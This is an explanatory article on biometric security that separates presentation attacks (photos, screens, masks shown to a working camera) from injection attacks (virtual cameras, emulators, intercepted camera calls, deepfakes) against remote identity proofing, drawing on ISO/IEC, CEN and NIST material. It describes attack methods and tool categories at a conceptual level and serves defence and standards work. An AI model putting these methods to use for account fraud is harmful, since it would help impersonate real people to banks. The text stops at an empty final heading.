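# Injection attacks and presentation attacks: how attacks that bypass a sensor are told apart from attacks that deceive it

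## The path from the world to a decision, and where it can be attacked

Injection attacks and presentation attacks are two ways of deceiving a machine that relies on a sensor. In a presentation attack, someone places something false in front of a working sensor, such as a printed photograph in front of a camera. In an injection attack, someone supplies false data in place of the sensor's. Both terms come from biometrics, the automated recognition of people by bodily or behavioural traits such as face, fingerprint or voice. Each kind of attack has its own technical standards in that field. The distinction also applies to any computer that acts on data from a camera, microphone or radar, including voice assistants and self-driving cars.

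When a bank's server receives video of a face, the data may not show whether a camera filmed a mask (a presentation attack) or a program supplied a file (an injection attack). The two attacks differ in how the data was produced, so it helps to trace the data from its origin.

### Opening a bank account by phone

Suppose a woman opens a bank account without visiting a branch. The bank's app asks her to photograph her identity card and then film her face for a few seconds. This is remote identity proofing, which means checking over the internet that a person is who they claim to be. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which the US standards agency writes for federal services, divide the job into resolution, validation and verification. The provider first collects enough evidence to single out one person, then confirms that the evidence is genuine, and finally verifies that the applicant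 is its rightful owner, in this case using the video of her face.

Light bounces off her face, and the phone's lens focuses it onto an image chip, a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell builds up an electric charge in proportion to the light that falls on it, and the chip reads the charges out as voltages. At this stage the picture is still analogue, a continuously varying physical quantity, and physical interference can alter it. A converter then measures each voltage and outputs a whole number, which turns the picture into digital data. The phone's image processor reconstructs the colours, suppresses noise and corrects the exposure. Biometric standards call the result a sample, their term for the digital data that a capture device produces, such as an image, a video or a recording. The capture device is the sensor together with its electronics.

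The bank's app gets its frames from the phone's operating system, not directly from the image chip. When the app requests a camera, the operating system supplies frames from whatever it has registered as one. The app then compresses and encrypts the frames and sends them over the network to the server. Encryption protects the frames only between the app and the server, so it offers no protection against frames substituted before they reach the app.

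On the bank's side, an anti-spoofing check usually runs before face recognition, the order *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes for remote face systems in general. Much of that check concerns liveness. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1, *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), defines liveness as the state of being alive, as shown by anatomy, involuntary reactions or deliberate behaviour. Signs of liveness include a pulse and turning one's head on request.

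Next comes feature extraction, the step that reduces a sample to a compact set of measurements by which one person differs from another. In current face recognition a machine-learning model does this work, that is, a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a large number of internal parameters to examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote out. The model turns the selfie into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, *a*, and the portrait on the identity card into a second list, *b*. A common way to compare them is to treat both as arrows in a space of many dimensions and take the cosine of the angle between them:

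*s* = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score *s* approaches 1 as the arrows come to point the same way. The bank sets a threshold *t* in advance and declares a match if *s* is at least *t*. Raising *t* keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers, so the setting is a compromise between security and convenience, as Bolle, Connell and colleagues at IBM observed in *Biometrics 101* (2002). The bank then combines the match result with the results of the liveness and document checks to decide whether to open the account.

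A match establishes very little by itself, because the cosine is the same wherever the two lists of numbers came from. According to the *Study Report on Biometrics in E-Authentication* (2007) by INCITS, an American standards committee, a biometric algorithm alone gives no assurance that the system captured the sample properly, that the sample came from a living person, or that nobody has tampered with the reference, the record to which the algorithm compares the sample.

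Account opening has a further weakness in this respect. In many biometric systems the reference sits in a database from an earlier, perhaps supervised, visit. Here the applicant supplies it herself, through the same phone, a minute before the selfie. The path therefore runs twice, once for the card and once for the face, and a fraudster can interfere with either run. Carta (2025), in *Injection attack*, accordingly lists forgeries of both: a mask or a doctored card that someone holds up to the camera, and a deepfaked face or a digital overlay on the card that never passes through a lens. (A deepfake is an image, video or voice that someone has generated or altered with AI so that it passes for a real person.)

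### Eight points, then nine

The usual map of where a biometric system can fail goes back to *An analysis of minutiae matching strength* (Ratha, Connell and Bolle, 2001). The paper is mostly about how hard it is to match minutiae (the ridge endings and forks in a fingerprint) by guesswork, but it also sets out the security holes of biometric systems in general. *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in Biometric Systems* (Abdullayeva, Imamverdiyev and colleagues, 2008) lists the map's eight points of attack. The figure in ISO/IEC 30107-1 has nine. Carta, who runs a testing laboratory and edits the forthcoming international standard on injection attacks, shows that figure with a label for each point. The table sets the two maps side by side. In it, a template is a stored set of reference features, and a probe is the set of features the system has just extracted from a new sample.

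| Place on the path | Eight-point diagram | Nine-point figure |
|---|---|---|
| At the capture device | 1. Show the sensor a fake finger, face or signature | 1. Presentation attack |
| Between capture and signal processing | 2. Replay a stored digital signal, bypassing the sensor | 2. Biometric data injection attack |
| Feature extraction | 3. Have malicious software produce the features | Override signal processor |
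| Between extraction and comparison | 4. Swap the extracted features for false ones | Modify probe |
| Comparison | 5. Falsify the matching scores | Override comparator |
| Stored references | 6. Tamper with the templates | Override or modify database |
| Between storage and comparison | 7. Alter templates on their way to the matcher | Modify biometric reference |
| Between comparison and decision | (no separate point) | Modify score |
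| Decision | 8. Override the final decision | Override decision |

The ninth point appears because the ISO/IEC figure draws comparison and decision as separate boxes, with a connection between them that can be attacked. Bolle and colleagues count eleven points, adding the enrolment centre, the channel from there to the database, and the application behind the system. INCITS counts thirteen. The number depends on how finely one divides the system and has no theoretical significance.

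Points 1 and 2 deserve separate treatment because, in the account-opening example, they lie at the capture device or just behind it, where the applicant has control. Everything from feature extraction onwards runs on machines that belong to the bank or its contractor, and ordinary computer security can protect it by restricting access to the database, checking that nobody has altered the code, and keeping the matcher somewhere safe. Bolle and colleagues also thought the danger was greatest at points 1 and 2, writing that the worst threat to a biometric system was someone presenting fake or previously acquired biometrics, "either physically or electronically".

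The standards have since treated these two points separately. ISO/IEC 30107-1 deals only with point 1, where someone presents a bodily characteristic or an object to "a sensor that is operating properly". It expressly excludes the modification, replacement or removal of the sensor, and the connection between the sensor and the rest of the system. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of the future standard 25456, covers point 2, where an attacker replaces the sample that the user provided at the capture device with another one before feature extraction. The draft calls this a Type 2 attack.

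An attack's position on the diagram does not always show whether it is a presentation attack or an injection attack. For example, a fraudster might replace the camera with a simulated one. INCITS classed this under data collection, its point 1, alongside fake fingers, while the ISO/IEC draft lists a falsified capture component as a method of injection. Both choices are defensible if we consider only the attack's position on the diagram. The newer ISO/IEC classification makes better sense once we consider what the bank has to assume when it accepts a selfie.

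### Two assumptions

It depends on two assumptions. The first, about the scene, is that what stood before the camera is what it seems to be, a living woman with her own face. The second, about the source, is that the data came from the sensor that captured that scene during this session.

The INCITS report has a longer list, which includes a real subject, a real sensor and a fresh sample. The first is an assumption about the scene, and the other two are assumptions about the source. Freshness is easy to overlook. If someone submits a video that the customer's own phone recorded last month, a real sensor did capture a real face, but the assumption about the source is still false because the camera did not produce the video today.

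Security technologist Bruce Schneier described the basic problem in *Biometrics* (1999). He imagines a system that asks Alice to mail in a photograph of herself, which it compares with the one on file. An attacker photographs Alice when she is not looking and mails in the picture later, which is much easier than making another face look like hers. The comparison works perfectly, but the system fails because it never checks when and where the photograph originated. Schneier adds that with a fingerprint reader on a network, an attacker would try to inject Alice's digital thumbprint into the communications rather than forge her thumb.

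A presentation attack breaks the assumption about the scene but not the one about the source. If a man wears a mask of the customer's face, the phone's camera still films what is in front of it at that moment and transmits it accurately. An injection attack breaks the assumption about the source. The app may receive somebody's face while the camera points at an empty kitchen, or there may be no scene at all. A simulated camera therefore counts as injection, wherever a diagram places the attack, because no physical sensor is filming anything.

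A deepfake can be used in either a presentation attack or an injection attack, depending on how it reaches the system. It is a presentation attack if someone plays the deepfake on a tablet held up to the phone's camera, and an injection attack if the same file replaces the camera's output.

The two assumptions are independent, so a liveness check can be right about what a video shows and still accept an attack. Suppose an attacker injects an old, unedited recording of the real customer. Her skin reflects light as skin does, she blinks, and a sufficiently sensitive analysis might even pick up her pulse. A test that looks only for signs of life could pass the recording because she was alive when she made it.

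### From the guarded gate to the customer's phone

For a long time, hardly anyone had to worry about the source of the data. In *Tigers Use Scent, Birds Use Calls*, Schneier (2009) writes that biometric identification works at the entrance to CIA headquarters "because there's a guard with a large gun" watching for people who try to fool the system. He also notes that an attacker cannot easily inject an old print where a trusted path connects the fingerprint reader to the stored print. The operator of such a gate secures the source by controlling the reader and the equipment it connects to, while the guard watches the scene in front of the reader.

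Remote account opening removes both protections. NIST describes remote proofing as a process in which the provider controls neither the location nor the devices, whereas on-site proofing, even at an unattended kiosk, uses the provider's equipment. The applicant owns the camera and administers the operating system that determines what the bank's app treats as a camera, so if the applicant is a fraudster, the bank is relying on evidence from a device the fraudster controls. The ISO/IEC draft makes partial control of the device a precondition of injection and states that an app cannot be certain its data came from the trusted capture device. It also notes that the degree of control varies, with substitution easier on an ordinary computer than on a phone and harder under human supervision.

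In 2007, INCITS sorted attacks by which of four assurance levels should require a defense against them. It placed fake fingers and masks at level three and untrusted capture devices at level four, as a concern only for the most sensitive transactions. A bank that lets customers use their own phones now deals with an untrusted capture device in every session.

Carta points to European law as one cause, since rules against money laundering and on electronic identity led banks, insurers and governments to adopt remote proofing faster. Another is progress against presentation attacks. Holding a screen with a deepfake up to a camera reduces image quality, and Carta reports that the best liveness detectors now spot screens easily. Injection avoids both problems, so a defence that works at the capture device gives attackers a reason to target the next step in the path.

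It is hard to say how far they have moved. Carta cites a 200% increase in injection attacks in 2023, from the consultancy Gartner, and a 783% increase in 2024, from iProov, which sells protection against them. These percentages are decent evidence that the attacks are becoming more common, but without the underlying counts it is hard to judge from them how common the attacks are.

A live agent on a video call restores only part of the protection that a gate provides. The agent can watch the applicant and ask questions, but sees only the output of the applicant's device. In NIST's description of remote proofing, the provider controls neither the place nor the equipment, whether or not an agent takes part. For its highest level of identity assurance, NIST requires an on-site session in which a trained agent deals with the applicant directly.

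## Presentation attacks: deceiving a working sensor

ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023), the testing part of the 30107 series, describes a presentation attack as showing the capture subsystem an artefact or a human characteristic "in a fashion intended to interfere with system policy". Someone must present an object or part of a body, a capture subsystem must receive it, and the purpose must be to get round the system's rules. Each condition admits some cases that a newcomer might not expect.

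### What the definition admits

In Part 1 of the series, ISO/IEC defines an artefact as an artificial object or representation that presents either a copy of biometric characteristics or a synthetic pattern. A photograph of the bank's customer qualifies, and so does a recording of her voice played into a microphone. A picture of a face that belongs to no real person also qualifies, because a synthetic pattern is enough. A ski mask fits the definition less well, since it copies nothing, but an annex to Part 3 lists it among artificial instruments because it can hide the wearer's identity.

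The term "human characteristics" covers attacks that need no artefact. The annex includes lifeless body parts, such as a dead finger on a fingerprint reader, and living parts altered by scarring, surgery or drugs that widen the pupil. It also includes unaltered characteristics presented in a deliberately awkward or imitative way, such as a forged signature, a mimicked voice, a grimace or the side of a finger. The annex also lists coercion, which it rates as the hardest type of attack to detect automatically. If a thief presses a sleeping man's thumb to his phone, for example, the thumb is alive and belongs to the right person. The object or body part that the attacker presents is called the presentation attack instrument.

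Besides requiring a working sensor, Part 1 considers only attacks by the person whose characteristics the device is capturing. This excludes a dishonest administrator who changes a result. It also excludes morphing, in which someone blends two people's portraits into one image that matches both and submits it at enrolment, when the system stores its reference. The attacker deceives the system with a manipulated sample and need not show anything false to a camera.

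The aim is the most awkward condition to apply. Part 1 defines a bona fide presentation as one without the goal of interfering with the system, but notes that PAD (presentation attack detection) cannot infer the subject's intent. Suppose two people put the side of a finger on a reader, one because she has never used a reader before and the other because he hopes to avoid a match. The two images may look alike, but his presentation is an attack and hers is bona fide under Part 3, which counts good-faith presentations by unskilled users. This causes little trouble in a laboratory, where the tester gave the instructions, but in everyday use PAD will sometimes flag an unskilled user's presentation as an attack.

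The same difficulty arises with the annex's entry for the zero-effort impostor, who shows his own face in the normal way and hopes to match somebody else. The entry appears in a table of attacks, although it describes a bona fide presentation.

### Impostors and concealers

A biometric impostor intends to pass for someone else, either a chosen victim or anyone enrolled in the system. A biometric concealer intends not to be recognised as anyone in the system's records. The fraudster who shows the bank's app a mask of the customer is an impostor, while a man on a watchlist who walks past an airport camera in disguise is a concealer. Christoph Busch, who convenes a working group in the ISO/IEC committee responsible for the series, has collected real cases. *PAD* (Busch, 2020) gives an armed robber in a latex mask as an example of concealment, and *Presentation Attack Detection* (Busch, 2024)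 shows a fingerprint from 1997 with a Z-shaped alteration.

According to Part 3, either kind of attacker can use any kind of instrument. They differ in that only the impostor needs a match at the comparison step. A concealer is not always a criminal. Part 3 mentions a person who is forced to unlock a device and would prefer it to stay locked. If she obscures her finger to keep it locked, she counts as an attacker, because the term covers anyone who works against the system's policy, whatever the motive.

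Covering one's face completely might seem the easy way to conceal it. But if the system can extract no features, it may demand another attempt or refer the case for special handling, and a concealer wants neither. Part 3 therefore describes a better concealment artefact as one that yields usable features which match no stored reference. That gets harder as the database grows. Suppose that a comparison with any one stranger's reference gives a false match with probability *f*, and that the comparisons are independent. A disguise that no longer resembles its wearer then matches none of *N* references with probability

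(1 − *f*)^*N*

For *f* = 1 in 100,000 and *N* = 100,000, this is about 37%, so the man in disguise would more likely than not match somebody else on the list.

### The three properties of an impostor's artefact

An impostor who is after a particular victim needs an artefact with three properties, which Part 3 sets out. It has to look like a natural characteristic to any PAD in place and to any checks on image quality, and the sample that the sensor takes from it has to contain features that match the victim's reference. One presentation has to achieve all of this, so the probabilities multiply:

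P(success) = P(passes PAD) × P(passes quality checks, given that) × P(matches, given both)

In a hypothetical case, a photograph that passes PAD 2% of the time, quality checks 95% of the time and comparison 90% of the time would succeed in about 1.7% of attempts. Improving the likeness would hardly raise the attacker's success rate.

A printed photograph often does well on image quality and matching but fails PAD. Its image quality can be excellent, and Part 3 warns that samples from artefacts are sometimes better than samples from people. *Introduction to Presentation Attack Detection in Face Biometrics and Recent Advances* (Hernandez-Ortega, Fierrez and colleagues, 2021) points out that face recognition does not check whether a face is real, so the photograph also matches well. The paper adds that most state-of-the-art systems without PAD are vulnerable to attacks this simple, which a person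 would easily notice. PAD can detect the photograph because its flatness, stillness and paper surface are unnatural for a face.

A video on a tablet removes one of those faults, since the face blinks and its mouth moves. It remains a flat picture on a screen, though, and a recording from last month cannot contain the customer's response to a request that the app makes today. (A deepfake that someone animates live might respond.)

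A mask has depth, and its wearer can turn his head on request, but matching the customer's face becomes a problem. A costume-shop mask may hide the wearer, but it will not look like the customer, and a realistic likeness usually requires good pictures of her from several angles. Busch puts the 2018 cost of one custom silicone mask at more than 3,000 dollars. Even then, PAD may detect the mask by its material.

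Part 3 notes that an attacker with a copy of the stored reference can potentially make an artefact from it. The attacker would then not need to copy the victim's face or finger directly, so a theft from the database may enable a later attack at the sensor.

### Why nobody can list every instrument

Part 3 groups attack instruments into species. Instruments of one species are made by the same method but reproduce different people's characteristics, such as silicone masks of twenty people made from one recipe. Part 3 calls a set of such masks of the same person a series. The term "species" is useful because PAD may respond more to the material and workmanship than to whose face it is, so a detector that catches every silicone mask might miss a mask made of another material.

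According to Part 3, differences in age, thickness, moisture, temperature and mixture could easily define tens of thousands of species from current materials for fingerprints alone. Nobody could test them all, and researchers keep adding more. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), for example, presents a dataset of nylon masks for evaluating how well face PAD generalises.

### Physical cues in a true reading

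Presentation attack detection (PAD) at the camera works because the camera accurately records what is in front of it. If that is a printed photograph, the video contains traces of the paper. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive methods, which examine a sample after capture, from active ones, which require the user to do something such as blink.

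Many passive methods start from texture. A long-established technique, the local binary pattern, turns fine surface detail into numbers. The program compares the brightness of each pixel, *g*c, with that of eight neighbours, *g*0 to *g*7. It writes 1 for each neighbour that is at least as bright and 0 for each that is darker, and the eight digits together give a number from 0 to 255:

LBP = Σ *s*(*g*p − *g*c) · 2^*p*, for *p* = 0 to 7, where *s*(*x*) = 1 if *x* ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise

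A histogram of these numbers across the face describes the face's texture, and a classifier learns from examples which histograms come from skin. Brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves the comparisons unchanged. But the method still needs a sharp picture, and Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues warn that texture analysis works badly in poor light. Howard and colleagues found that low light roughly quadrupled the odds that commercial passive systems would reject a genuine user.

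Screens can also leave broad bands, called moiré, in the picture when the regular grid of cells on the camera's image chip samples the screen's regular grid of pixels. If 11 rows of screen pixels fall on every 10 rows of cells, the picture shows one band every 10 cells. A Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into repeating waves, reveals such bands as sharp peaks. A silicone mask has no pixel grid, so the absence of peaks does not prove that a face is real. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) presents an AI model that can analyze both frequencies and local binary patterns. In one of its examples, the frequency analysis of a masked face gave no strong evidence of an attack, but the local binary patterns did, and the model classified the face as a spoof.

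Depth cameras detect flatness more directly. Some project a known pattern of light and calculate the shape of the face from how the pattern bends. Others, which the University of Reading's *Spotting the Impostor* also describes, measure time of flight, the time *t* that light takes to reach a surface and return. The distance to the surface is *d* = *ct*/2, where *c* is the speed of light. Light from an ear ten centimetres further back than the tip of the nose returns about 0.67 billionths of a second later. A good mask has this kind of relief, unlike a photograph.

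Ordinary cameras can sometimes detect a flat image by how it moves. When someone holds up a tablet, the face on it and the background around the face shake together, while a real head moves independently of the wall behind it. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues describe methods that measure the correlation between face and background movement.

Skin also absorbs and scatters light differently from paper or plastic. Busch (2014), in *PAD on Smartphones*, used the difference in reflection in phone pictures to tell real fingers from artefacts. Such differences are easier to measure with infrared and thermal cameras, which most devices lack. *A Combined Feature-Based Framework for Disguise and Spoofing Detection* (2026) cites the cost of extra hardware as a drawback.

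Blood flow can help distinguish a real face from a fake, however convincing the fake looks. Each heartbeat changes the volume of blood in the skin, which alters the skin's colour too slightly for people to notice. Remote photoplethysmography averages the colour of the face in each video frame and searches the resulting series for a regular rhythm. A pulse of 72 beats a minute appears as a peak at 1.2 cycles per second in the frequency spectrum. Longer recordings measure the pulse more precisely, because a recording of *T* seconds can separate rhythms only if they are at least about 1/*T* cycles per second apart. For a ten-second recording, that is about six beats a minute. The method is attractive against masks because real faces have a pulse signal and masks do not (*Learning Knowledge-based Prompts for Robust 3D Mask Presentation Attack Detection*, 2025). It is less reliable against a screen,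 since a good video of a living person may preserve the pulse signal.

A prompt is a better defense against a replayed video. The app might ask for a particular eye movement or a few spoken words, which a recording would match only by luck. Hernandez-Ortega and colleagues also mention tests of involuntary responses, such as the eye's reaction to a visual stimulus. Prompts take time and require genuine users to cooperate, and they do little against a mask whose wearer can follow instructions.

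Because no single cue catches every attack, developers combine cues, increasingly by training neural networks on examples. In *Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture*, Ramachandra, Vetrekar and colleagues (2026) trace the field from hand-designed measures of texture, motion and pulse to models that relate images to text. Such a model can work from written descriptions of what to look for, and *Learning Unknown Spoof Prompts for Generalized Face Anti-Spoofing* (2025) lists several, including paper texture, visible mask borders and shadows that fall the wrong way. Ramachandra and colleagues still call generalisation a major challenge. A network may learn the lighting or the camera in its training pictures along with the difference between skin and silicone, and then perform worse when those conditions change.

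Many of these cues concern signs of life, and people often use "liveness detection" as a synonym for PAD, but in Part 1 it is only a subset. Busch gives the example of make-up that imitates another person's face. A liveness check is not sufficient because the wearer is alive, and looking for make-up is unreliable because genuine users wear it too. Altered fingerprints pose a similar problem. According to Part 3, a mechanism for recognising artificial characteristics is unlikely to detect them.

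### The limit of a PAD certificate

Part 3 is limited to the capture device, as Part 1 is, and does not assess the security of the whole system. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 4*, which adapts the tests to mobile devices, has the same limit and also excludes devices that rely solely on remote recognition. Part 4 may therefore not cover a customer whose phone sends her facial data to the bank's server for comparison, even though its title suggests that it fits her case best.

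A certificate for passing these tests is evidence of how a product handles instruments such as photographs, screens and masks when a laboratory presents them to a working sensor. Even if the product caught every one, the result could not be used to estimate how often it accepts an injected file. ISO/IEC warns in its draft standard on injection attacks that mature PAD may create confidence in remote identity checks although other threats remain. PAD software may still catch some injected fakes, for instance if a deepfake's skin has an unnatural texture, but tests with physical instruments do not measure that ability. Moiré and paper texture arise when a camera films a screen or a print, which an attacker who injects a clean video of the customer does not need to do.

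## Injection attacks: replacing what the sensor reported

To use a clean video of a bank's customer, a fraudster must get it into the bank's app as though the phone's camera had just filmed it. CEN, the European Committee for Standardization, published a specification on such attacks, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. It approved the document for a provisional three years and committed to asking its members after two years whether to make it a full European Standard. The ISO/IEC draft of April 2025 reuses much of the text, and Carta edited both documents. ISO/IEC circulated that draft, a first working version, for comment until June 2025, so the finished standard may differ.

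### A false sample in place of a real one

CEN/TS 18099 defines a biometric data injection attack as using an injection attack method "to interfere with the biometric system by replacing the original data sample" with an injection attack instrument before feature extraction. The original sample is the one the capture component took. ISO/IEC uses the same definition, except that it says "subsystem" instead of "component".

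The instrument of an injection attack is data, rather than the object or body part used in a presentation attack. An attacker who instead swaps the list of numbers that the bank's model has extracted from the selfie is modifying the probe, which the ISO/IEC figure shows as a separate point of attack.

Read literally, the wording requires a genuine sample for the false one to replace, but when an attacker uses a simulated camera, no sensor has captured anything. CEN and ISO/IEC avoid this problem by defining injection itself more broadly, as a change to a data flow "by modifying the data source or overwriting the data". A simulated camera changes the source, while a program that replaces pictures on their way from a real camera overwrites the data.

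Outside the standards, people use the terms more loosely. A trade-press article, Biometric Update's *Highly scalable biometric injection spoof attacks on the way*, calls injection "a form of biometric presentation attack". Even the cover of the Slovenian edition of CEN/TS 18099 has a German title that means "digital presentation attacks in biometric systems". This may lead a buyer to expect a PAD certificate to cover injected video.

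### Two separate choices

In CEN and ISO/IEC's classification, an attack type is a method combined with a species of instrument. The method is the way the false sample gets into the data path, and the instrument is the false sample itself. "Species" has the same meaning as it does for masks. ISO/IEC's example is a set of face deepfakes made with the same software.

*Principles of Designing Robust Remote Face Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides the attacker's work the same way, into crafting the content and bypassing the sensor. The two tasks require different skills. Making a convincing video of a stranger takes image software and good pictures of them, while getting the video into an app takes knowledge of phones and operating systems. A fraudster can buy either. According to ISO/IEC, the choice of instrument depends on the kind of data the service asks for, and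 the choice of method depends on the platform the service runs on.

An annex to the draft lists six methods and six instruments from a survey of face injection by Carta and colleagues. Pairing each method with each instrument gives 36 attack types, though not every pair is useful against every service. A defence that stops one type may fail against another that shares its method or instrument. For example, a bank that rejects a deepfake only because it recognises the virtual camera may accept the same deepfake by another route. If the bank rejects it only because the mouth looks blurred, an attacker may succeed by sending an unaltered recording through the same virtual camera.

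### False cameras and intercepted pictures

Because an app accepts pictures from whatever the operating system has registered as a camera, an attacker can supply a false capture component. ISO/IEC gives four examples:

- A software virtual camera is a program that the operating system treats as a camera but that takes its video from another source. Many people use one innocently, to add effects to video calls.
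- A hardware virtual camera is a physical device that does the same job.
- An external capture card feeds a video signal from another machine into a computer, where it can pass for a webcam.
- An emulator imitates a whole phone on a computer, so that the bank's app runs on a simulated phone with a simulated camera.

Voice recognition has an equivalent in the virtual microphone.

The attacker can also leave the real camera running and replace its pictures in transit. One way is to intercept function calls, the requests one piece of software makes to another. When the app requests a picture, the attacker's program intercepts the request and returns a different picture from the one the camera took. Another way is a man-in-the-middle attack, in which the attacker gets between two parts of the system and alters the data passing between them. Encryption gives limited protection here because the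 attacker owns the phone at one end of the connection.

For the World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026), researchers collected eight camera-injection tools discussed or advertised on darknet forums, Telegram and other social media. Four intercepted an app's requests to the camera, and three installed a false camera in the operating system. The eighth was a hybrid that drew synthetic content over the real camera's preview or copied the video stream to false cameras. The researchers considered interception easier to build but usually detectable, because it commonly requires removing the phone's built-in restrictions, which leaves traces. A false camera in the operating system is harder for an app to detect because it appears as genuine hardware to every app on the device.

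ISO/IEC's draft contradicts itself on whether a software virtual camera can work on a phone. The main text calls installing a virtual capture device on a mobile device "more challenging but still possible", but an annex states that software virtual cameras cannot be used on a smartphone because the operating system gives priority to the built-in camera. The annex is wrong, at least for Android. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, includes an exercise in which security testers used a virtual camera app against a mobile identity check. The app worked on ordinary Android phones with the manufacturer's restrictions still in place. The makers of four of the eight tools in the World Economic Forum's research also claimed that their tools worked without removing such restrictions, although some of these still left detectable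 traces. The other four tools needed the restrictions removed.

Phones are still harder to attack than computers, and ISO/IEC expects an attack on a mobile app to require expertise in reverse-engineering such apps. Xu and colleagues add that the way to bypass a sensor depends on the device's type and model, its operating system and the app's version. A method that works on one phone may therefore fail on another, or on the same phone after an update.

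### Recordings, altered faces and invented people

ISO/IEC sorts instruments by how far they depart from a genuine sample. An unmodified sample is a complete recording other than the one the system expected, such as a video from an earlier session. Submitting one is a replay attack. Xu and colleagues note that a replay contains no artefacts, the small visual faults that reveal a manipulated image, because the recording is unaltered. But a replay may not fit the service's prompts. An attacker may join several recordings to match them, though this can leave audible or visible cuts.

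A modified sample starts from a real person's biometric data. In face re-enactment, software animates a still photograph by copying movements from a video. In a face swap, it puts the victim's face on the attacker's moving head. Voices can be faked with text-to-speech, which reads typed words in the victim's voice, or voice conversion, which turns one person's speech into another's. ISO/IEC also includes morphed portraits, which the presentation attack standards leave out. If someone injects a morph of several faces when opening an account, all of those people may be able to use it.

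An attacker can prepare a modified sample in advance or generate it live, trading quality against flexibility. He can take as long as he likes to remove flaws from a prepared deepfake, so ISO/IEC expects these attacks to have the best quality. But the video shows only the actions he thought of beforehand. A live deepfake can respond to any request, because the attacker does what the service asks and the software changes his face as he moves. According to ISO/IEC, live fakes usually contain many defects.

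An artificial sample, such as an AI-generated face or fingerprint, represents a person who does not exist. It is poorly suited to impersonating a particular customer, but it suits attackers who want to hide their identity. In ISO/IEC's examples, attackers inject synthetic irises and fingerprints for this purpose when they enrol.

Xu and colleagues add adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a machine-learning model give the wrong output. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. An attacker usually needs to query the target model many times or practise on a similar one. Xu and colleagues rate the likelihood of these attacks as low, replays as medium and injected deepfakes as high. These ratings are judgements about what each attack requires, not measurements.

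Three scenarios in the ISO/IEC draft show how a service's checks limit the attacker's options. If a website asks only for a selfie, the attacker can use a stolen or invented portrait. If an app asks the user to turn her head, smile and blink, the attacker needs a video of those three actions. If a trained operator on a video call asks random questions and tells the applicant to pass a hand in front of her face, the attacker needs a good live face swap and has to fool a person as well as the software.

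### What has to go right for the attacker

ISO/IEC lists four conditions for a successful injection at enrolment, when the system creates a reference, and five at verification, when it compares a new sample with that reference.

| Condition | Enrolment | Verification |
|---|---|---|
| The false sample replaces the genuine one | Required | Required |
| The system can process the false sample | Into a reference | Into a sample for comparison |
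| The comparison produces a match | Not required | Required |
| The system's security procedures leave room for the attack | Required | Required |
| Any injection attack detection (IAD) fails to flag it | Required | Required |

When a new customer opens a bank account, the app compares her face with the portrait on her identity card, so all five conditions apply even though this is an enrolment in the everyday sense. The match is an obstacle for an impostor who has stolen a real card, because his false video has to resemble the person pictured on it.

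The obstacle nearly disappears if the attacker supplies both pictures. He can invent a face, put it on a forged card and inject a video of the same face. The bank then compares one of his pictures with another, and the cosine between the two lists of numbers should be close to 1. To stop him, the bank would have to detect the forged card, the false video or the way the video arrived. Better face recognition would not help, because the two faces do match.

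### Experiments and inspections

In 2022, Carta and colleagues injected video into a remote identity proofing service that used a passport and face recognition. In 2023, they attacked state-of-the-art face PAD and concluded, in the paper's title, that video injection "can even challenge" such systems. The studies are good evidence that specialists can carry out the attack, but weaker evidence about other products, because a successful injection depends so much on the particular device and app.

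Xu and colleagues at Amazon's cloud-computing business evaluated recently published anti-spoofing models on public datasets and found that the models struggled with injected deepfakes, replays and adversarial noise. They argue that this is because a model that examines a single image looks for artefacts and does not verify that anyone is present. They would use these models only for low-value transactions on a sensor platform that the operator trusts. The models came from academic research, so commercial products with further checks may do better.

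Wang, Luo and Lau analysed 18 face-recognition kits for Android in *The Living Dead*, which they presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2023. App developers buy these kits as ready-made components from specialist companies. The researchers found that 11 of them had an insecure design or implementation. They assumed an attacker who has a photograph of the victim and complete control of his own phone. Their attacks needed no deepfake.

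Many of the weaknesses come from dividing the work between phone and server. In the most popular arrangement, the phone runs a liveness check on the camera's video and then sends a few pictures to the server, so people with a poor signal don't have to upload a hundred or so frames. But this means that the liveness check runs on the attacker's own device. Some kits allowed the phone to change the list of movements the user had to perform, or the score needed to pass. Others returned a liveness result and a picture without securely tying them together, so an attacker could keep the favourable result and replace the picture.

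Swapping that picture counts as injection because it happens before the server extracts features from it. But it happens after the phone's liveness check, which may have correctly detected a living person who was not the person in the swapped picture. Lowering the pass score is a different attack, because it interferes with the processing without replacing a sample. The figure of 11 out of 18 therefore does not count the kits vulnerable to injection or measure how often attacks succeed. It does suggest that ordinary software faults can matter as much as the quality of a fake. Wang and colleagues also found that most of the financial apps using such kits included an insecure one.

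The World Economic Forum's researchers assessed 17 face-swapping tools and the eight camera-injection tools, all collected between July 2024 and April 2025. Five of the face-swapping tools could swap faces in real time, and three of those could send their output to a virtual camera or an equivalent. Six of the 17 preserved fine facial expressions well. The researchers relied on the tools' documentation and websites and did not test the face-swapping tools directly, so these figures describe what the makers claimed.

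For the camera-injection tools, the World Economic Forum reports a mixture of observations and aggregated tests. Most tools had trouble keeping in time with randomised prompts, and only one showed partial success. Some could get past checks that ran in a web browser, but they generally failed against apps with built-in integrity checks and prompts. The Forum nonetheless concludes from its evaluation of 25 tools that moderate-quality face swaps, combined with injection, can deceive certain biometric systems. That is plausible, and other evidence supports it, but reading the documentation of 17 tools cannot show it. The fairly reassuring results on timing are also becoming outdated, since the collection ended in April 2025 and the Forum expected face swaps to improve quickly.

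### Frauds, an exercise and a product for sale

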